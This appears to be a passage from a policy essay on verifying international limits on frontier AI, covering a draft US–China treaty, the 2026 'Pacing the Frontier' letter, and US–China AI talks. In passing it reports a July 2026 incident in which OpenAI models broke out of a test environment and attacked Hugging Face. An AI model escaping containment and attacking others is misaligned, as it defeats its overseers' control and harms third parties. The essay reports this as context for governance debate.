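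The revised draft would also give its two founders, China and the United States, more power to protect themselves. Under the version on the book's website, a majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection. The revised draft requires consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. Western governments refused to give the Soviet Union such a veto over test-ban inspections, for good reason. A veto would arouse suspicion, and each country could still use its own intelligence, but neither would be as useful as inspecting the site.

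In reply, Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the danger of extinction would accept measures they now reject. That is possible, since Gorbachev accepted inspections that Soviet leaders had refused for decades. Political positions can change faster than engineers can develop a secure chip. But nobody can plan when such a change will happen, and a government that refuses inspectors may have to wait for better devices anyway.

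### Enforcement within states

Some governments might sign in good faith and still fail to find all their chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If the true number is 100,000 and the Chinese authorities recover 99 per cent, someone who gathered the remaining 1,000 in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Sales records, police stings and payments to owners who hand in their chips would all help. According to the commentary, data centres with 10,000 chips should be fairly easy to find, it is unclear how hard those with 1,000 would be to find, and clusters smaller than 100 may be quite difficult.

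Under American law, the government could take control of privately owned chips but would have to pay for them. It is also unclear how far the government could suppress research by private citizens. Since 1946, the law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen discovers it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing better training methods would affect many more people and probably reach the courts quickly.

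A government that meant to cheat would be a greater danger, because it could hide chips from a search it was running itself. The draft addresses this by letting the United States and China each check the other independently, and by offering informants protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty like this would be adopted only if people were widely worried about AI, so more people involved in a secret project might be willing to report it. Even so, few governments would rely on informants alone after the Soviet biological programme.

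### If the treaty fails

A cheater might have secretly continued the frontier training and research that honest parties had given up. The draft allows a state to withdraw with 12 months' notice, but requires it to surrender or disable its AI chips before leaving. A state that wanted to race ahead would be unlikely to comply. The commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

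As a last resort, the draft would let parties sabotage, seize or bomb the computers of any state trying to build superintelligence. The precedents in the commentary include attacks on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least credible against those two countries, which are also the most able to break the treaty.

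Destroying all AI chips would give honest parties more time, perhaps a decade or longer, because a cheater would have to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can watch the chips that remain. Gathering chips in known places would also make them easier to disable. They argue that a cheater who succeeded would endanger itself along with everyone else, though this would deter only a government that shared their fear of superintelligence.

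Honest parties would at least keep their chips and engineers, so they could resume development if the treaty collapsed. But they would have to restart from the models and methods they had when the treaty began, and their rival might be years ahead. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

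### Audits instead of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less restrictive agreement, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

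Governments might accept this treaty sooner, because it would let their companies keep advancing and would not ban research. An honest party would also fall less far behind if another party cheated. But auditors would have to recognise a dangerous model in time to stop it, whereas inspectors enforcing MIRI's limits would mainly have to measure computing. Scher and colleagues chose a fixed limit because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips under a system of audits, since a developer could avoid an audit by not declaring its training run.

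## The 2026 calls to pace AI and the US–China talks

The best-known appeals for restraint in 2026 were more modest than either of these treaties. Their supporters wanted governments to prepare to slow AI development, which they called "pacing the frontier", but mostly left open whether and when to slow it. Over the same months, the United States and China began to discuss AI risks but did not negotiate a limit on AI development.

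### The July letter

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said competition made every company and country unwilling to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the tools and institutions governments would need if they ever chose to slow automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300.

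The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's success to distinguishing between preparing to slow down and slowing down, which let people sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. The signatories he quotes disagree about what should follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks governments may soon want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposes stopping. A third, Jason Wolfe, would start with more openness inside the United States and build the capacity for verifiable international coordination, though "maybe we never need to use it".

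The letter's signatories never say that limits must wait for verification tools. But they ask for the tools now, leave limits for later, if at all, and do not say when preparation should end. A government that disliked limits could fund research for years without adopting any, and truthfully say that it was doing everything the industry's own staff had asked. This position would be harder to maintain if the research succeeded, because the government could no longer claim that the tools did not exist.

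Nate Soares of MIRI, which published the draft treaty, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger of extinction. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help at all once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, governments would need to be able to enforce a halt, and tools designed for a brief slowdown might not be enough.

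### Proposals that followed

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

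Evaluators inside a company can start work before anyone has built a secure monitoring device, so this part of the plan resembles the limits-first approach. They would also learn what an inspector needs to see. But they would report on American companies to people whom those companies or the US government trust, so the Chinese government would have little reason to trust their reports.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the letter's claims and found "pacing" too vague to guide policy. It proposes an if-then version, in which analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI. This is much looser than a cap on training compute, because AI could still improve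 much faster than it does today.

Several of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead a consortium with industry to build and test verification tools. The consortium would set up shared test equipment, offer prizes and coordinate the construction of a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. American officials would use their dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

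IFP also recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring computing abroad, which no other country can veto. But China could veto nearly everything IFP wants from the dialogue, and the report's call for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment gives it a reason to. IFP wants those controls to extend the American lead and so give Washington more time and leverage. Chinese officials who already suspect that safety talks are a way to hold China back could cite that recommendation as proof.

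The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written shortly before talks planned for September, starts from what the two governments might both fear. The think tank argues that the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in preventing a rogue AI from causing chaos that threatens its rule, and probably thinks an American company is the likeliest to release one. It suggests that American officials open with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two sides would then aim for:

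- an emergency channel for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for pacing
- a working group on how each country uses testing and restrictions, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The shared definition comes closest to a limit because it would settle what has to happen before the governments act. The phrase comes from China, where a post by the state broadcaster CCTV had asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. Publishing safety research needs no verification. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain from publishing even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer.

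On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which organises international work on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, including Chinese and Western specialists. The paper considers how to turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked using oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. According to its abstract, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more testing and more contact with officials and industry.

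| Proposal | Does it name a limit? | A standard for readiness? | A judge? | A date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei's three steps | No | No | Evaluators inside companies, but not for a treaty | No |
| IFP's summary | No, it leaves thresholds to later analysis | No | CAISI would write guidelines, but only for the United States | No |
| Center for American Progress | No, but it wants a definition of threats that would justify pacing | No | A joint working group would discuss the question, not decide it | Only for the group's next meeting |
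| Abstract of Shih and colleagues | No | No, but it discusses checkable claims | No | No |

Leaving these things out made the proposals easier to support, but it also lets a government accept any of them while remaining free to delay. Although Shih and colleagues make a smaller request than the others, they may have done the most to reduce that freedom, because governments cannot agree on how well a tool must work until they know which claim it should check. A list that Chinese and Western researchers drew up together would be harder for either government to dismiss as the other side's invention.

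### What the governments have agreed and refused

China announced an AI dialogue with the United States as a formal result of the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that the United States at first issued no matching statement. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that some earlier talks turned into an exchange of grievances and that unrelated disputes derailed others.

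On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. According to the Center for American Progress, American officials had instead suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held a dialogue that month even as President Trump rejected guardrails in public.

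Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September. Before they met, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, in a remark that Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relayed from Bloomberg. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI.)

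On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover pre-release tests of advanced models, human control, and direct reporting of serious incidents. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

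Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. In a speech there Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would restrict or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

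Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This understanding is not a binding limit, since no written statement from the talks included it, as VOA later reported. The governments have not defined a major operation or said how much human involvement is enough. They also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

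Even so, the presidents reached this understanding without waiting for a way to verify it, which would be very hard to do. An outsider can see that missiles have been launched but not whether an officer made the decision or approved a machine's recommendation without reading it. The two leaders could agree easily because neither government has much to gain from letting software start a war. Similarly, the United States had little use for germ weapons when it accepted an unverified ban on them. Both governments would have to give up far more under a cap on training.

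### Is verification what they are waiting for?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly said that it would accept a limit on advanced AI once it could check compliance. If verification-first were in force, at least one of them would have said so. Better verification would weaken some of their objections but not others.

| Objection | Would better verification answer it? |
|---|---|
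| Bessent: the United States cannot pause because China won't | Partly. It could show whether China had paused, but could not make China willing to. |
| Trump: the United States opposes anything that would control or stifle AI | No |
| Bessent: American companies must keep their lead | No |
| CCTV: Washington must first prove that its rules bind American companies | Largely. Audits that China trusted could show this. |
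| Chinese state media: Washington confuses AI safety with a blockade | No. The complaint is about export controls. |

The main obstacle at present is that the governments do not want a limit, or have not decided whether they do. Much of the evidence that China refuses to slow down comes from Trump and Bessent, who had their own reasons for saying so. Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, but that is not an offer to stop training larger models. Trump's position is also unclear. He may distinguish "globalist" rules from a bargain with Xi alone, which would make his November remarks consistent, but he has not said what that bargain would limit.

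A state that only doubts the verification tools should be able to say what evidence would satisfy it. It would fund research, let the other side's experts examine some of its own equipment, and propose an alternative to any check it rejected. The 1987 missile talks suggest a test that would also work here, which is to offer a government the inspections it demands. Washington could offer Beijing an audit of an American company, which would answer CCTV's complaint, and ask for an audit of a Chinese company in return.

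The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already addressed most of that complaint. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the federal government runs an unofficial licensing system for the most advanced American models, and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. That view seems too generous, because the terms of the licensing system are secret and the audits are more than a year away, so Chinese officials still cannot see how strictly the rules bind American companies.

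In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire doubts that Beijing would negotiate in good faith. He recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls until China's calculations change. If he is right about China, making limits depend on China being satisfied with the verification tools would give Beijing a veto. But more pressure would also make sincere Chinese doubts harder to distinguish from a refusal, because a government facing tighter export controls has good reason to distrust an offer of inspection.

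### Who could use the condition as a veto

Verification-first is not yet official policy, but either government could adopt it as soon as negotiations over a limit became serious. A small change to Bessent's remark about the Chinese, from "they won't pause" to "we couldn't tell if they paused", would make it an argument for verification-first. The second version is harder to argue with because it is largely true of hidden clusters and small-scale research.

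Either government in a two-country agreement could block the limit by declaring itself unsatisfied with verification. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could also block it if the president submitted it as a treaty, and senators who opposed any limit could cite doubts about verification, as some opponents of the test ban did. A president could avoid that vote by making a political commitment instead, but a successor could drop it just as easily.

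If limits had to wait for verification, companies could block them without opposing the agreement. They own most of the data centres where engineers need to test verification tools, and they know how their chips and networks behave. By delaying access, they could keep the tools from becoming ready. This would embarrass the companies that endorsed the July letter, at least while the public remembered the letter.

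China may gain another way to delay as it replaces American chips with its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China is building up its own chip industry. Monitors designed for Nvidia's equipment would not automatically work on Chinese chips, and engineers would need Beijing's permission to study those chips. If Beijing refused, it could later object that nobody had shown the monitors to be reliable on them.

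### A shared goal against a guarantee

David Manheim, who works on policy for catastrophic risks, argues that governments need only a shared goal to begin talks. On this view, they don't have to wait for a treaty text, a threshold or a working monitor, because writing the rules is the negotiators' job.

The 1958 Geneva conference of experts supports Manheim's point that the goal matters, because the Soviet Union and the United States entered it with different purposes and later quarreled over its results. American and Chinese officials could repeat this mistake if one side thinks the dialogue is about keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists and the other thinks it is about limiting both states. Both presidents can endorse the phrase "human control" without committing to stop anything.

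The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, politicians and other public figures launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that AI must not cross, with strong means of enforcement. It left governments to decide exactly where to draw the lines, so it too asked them to agree on a goal before the rules were complete. As of late November 2026, nothing that the United States and China have announced comes close to such an agreement. The military understanding resembles a red line but is unwritten and has no means of enforcement. The two presidents expect to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes a worldwide agreement by the deadline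 very unlikely.

Missing the deadline could embarrass governments but will have no legal consequence, because campaigners chose the date and no government accepted it.

Defenders of verification-first can reply to Manheim that a shared goal is not enough. Two governments may sincerely want the same outcome and still race, because each would suffer if it held back and the other did not. Even Wagman, who wants an agreement, concedes this.

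A simple example shows where each argument applies. Suppose a government rates the possible outcomes like this:

- 0 if it holds back while its rival races
- 2 if both race
- 3 if both hold back
- 4 if it races while its rival holds back

This government does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Even perfect proof that the rival was complying would not persuade it to hold back, so verification could help only by leading to penalties for cheating.

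Now suppose the government comes to fear losing control of its own AI, so the value of racing ahead alone falls from 4 to 2.5. If *q* is the chance that its rival complies, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 0.8. The shared goal has made an agreement possible, as Manheim would expect, but the government still needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will comply. These numbers are invented, and a more frightened government would need less assurance.

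American companies and the US government have recently restrained AI without assurance that China would do the same, when doing so sacrificed little. After models escaped from tests in July, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training without asking Chinese companies to follow, and largely resumed it once they had improved their safeguards. The US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, but did not restrict downloadable Chinese models. The pauses were short, however, and a company that cannot sell a model can still use it to develop the next one. Neither case suggests that Washington would accept a long halt in training without a way to verify that China had stopped too.

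### Ways to put an end to waiting

If governments made a limit depend on verification, they could still avoid waiting indefinitely. One way is for the treaty to set a date on which the parties must judge the verification tools, whatever state the tools are in. Finke's plan for a fixed period of limits uses a similar device, but to settle the conditions for further development rather than to judge the tools.

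A review date forces governments to say whether verification tools are ready, but they can still say no. If two governments review the tools once a year, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of declaring them ready, both will say yes at only one review in four on average. There is a 42 per cent chance that they will still be waiting after three years. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year, a dangerous model would by then need about a twenty-seventh as much. And if one government does not want the limit, it will never say yes, and the reviews will go on indefinitely.

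The drafters could reverse the default, so that the limit takes effect on the review date unless both governments agree that the tools have failed. One reluctant government could then no longer block the limit by objecting. But it would probably anticipate this and refuse to sign or ratify the treaty, or withdraw just before the review date. Reversing the default therefore works best against a government that signs willingly and later changes its mind.

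The two governments could also let someone else decide whether the verification tools are good enough. Daley proposes a panel that both governments trust to examine claims that a cheater could defeat the checks, and Shih and colleagues want research on verification that both countries can trust. If such a panel made the final decision and had the same 50 per cent chance of approving the tools each year, the chance of still waiting after three years would fall from 42 to about 13 per cent. If the treaty also fixed in advance the standard the tools must meet, a government would find it harder to invent a new objection each time engineers met the last one.

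A reluctant state could still obstruct the panel. It could reject every candidate for membership, withhold the chips the panel needed to test, or insist that the panel decide by consensus, which would bring back the veto. Governments in the biological weapons working group have blocked progress this way for years. An odd number of members, a deadline for appointments and a neutral body to fill empty seats would help. But great powers seldom give outsiders the final say on their security, and the United States and China would probably both demand a right to leave.

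A bolder design would bring the limit into force provisionally with existing checks, and let it lapse if better checks had not passed an agreed test by a set date. An honest party would know that its exposure to undetected cheating would end. SALT I is a partial precedent. Its freeze on missile launchers was due to last five years while the two sides negotiated a better agreement, but its end did not depend on how well any verification instrument performed.

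Under this design, a party that wants the limit to end can make the checks fail, for example by denying access to a test site and then pointing out that the test was incomplete. The treaty could extend the limit automatically whenever the panel found that a party had caused the failure, but that party might then leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default for individual data centres. Their rule requires chips that inspectors cannot check to be switched off, so the limit becomes stricter when the tools fail. Governments would find this much harder to accept than a limit that expires.

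Finally, governments could start with what they can already check. AI Frontiers proposes sending human inspectors into AI companies now, and Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first. The United States and China could count chips at a few declared data centres and require notice of very large training runs, then add stricter limits as verification tools improve. The United States took a similar approach in 1960, when it offered to ban only the larger underground nuclear tests and lower the threshold as seismology advanced.

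A reluctant state has less excuse to refuse these first steps, because immature technology is not a good reason to avoid counting chips. It could still claim that inspectors would steal secrets, or accept the easy limits and then block every stricter one. After the partial test ban of 1963, the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades. To prevent a repeat, the first agreement could set dates for later negotiations and the standard that new verification tools must meet, but no clause could oblige either country to accept the result.
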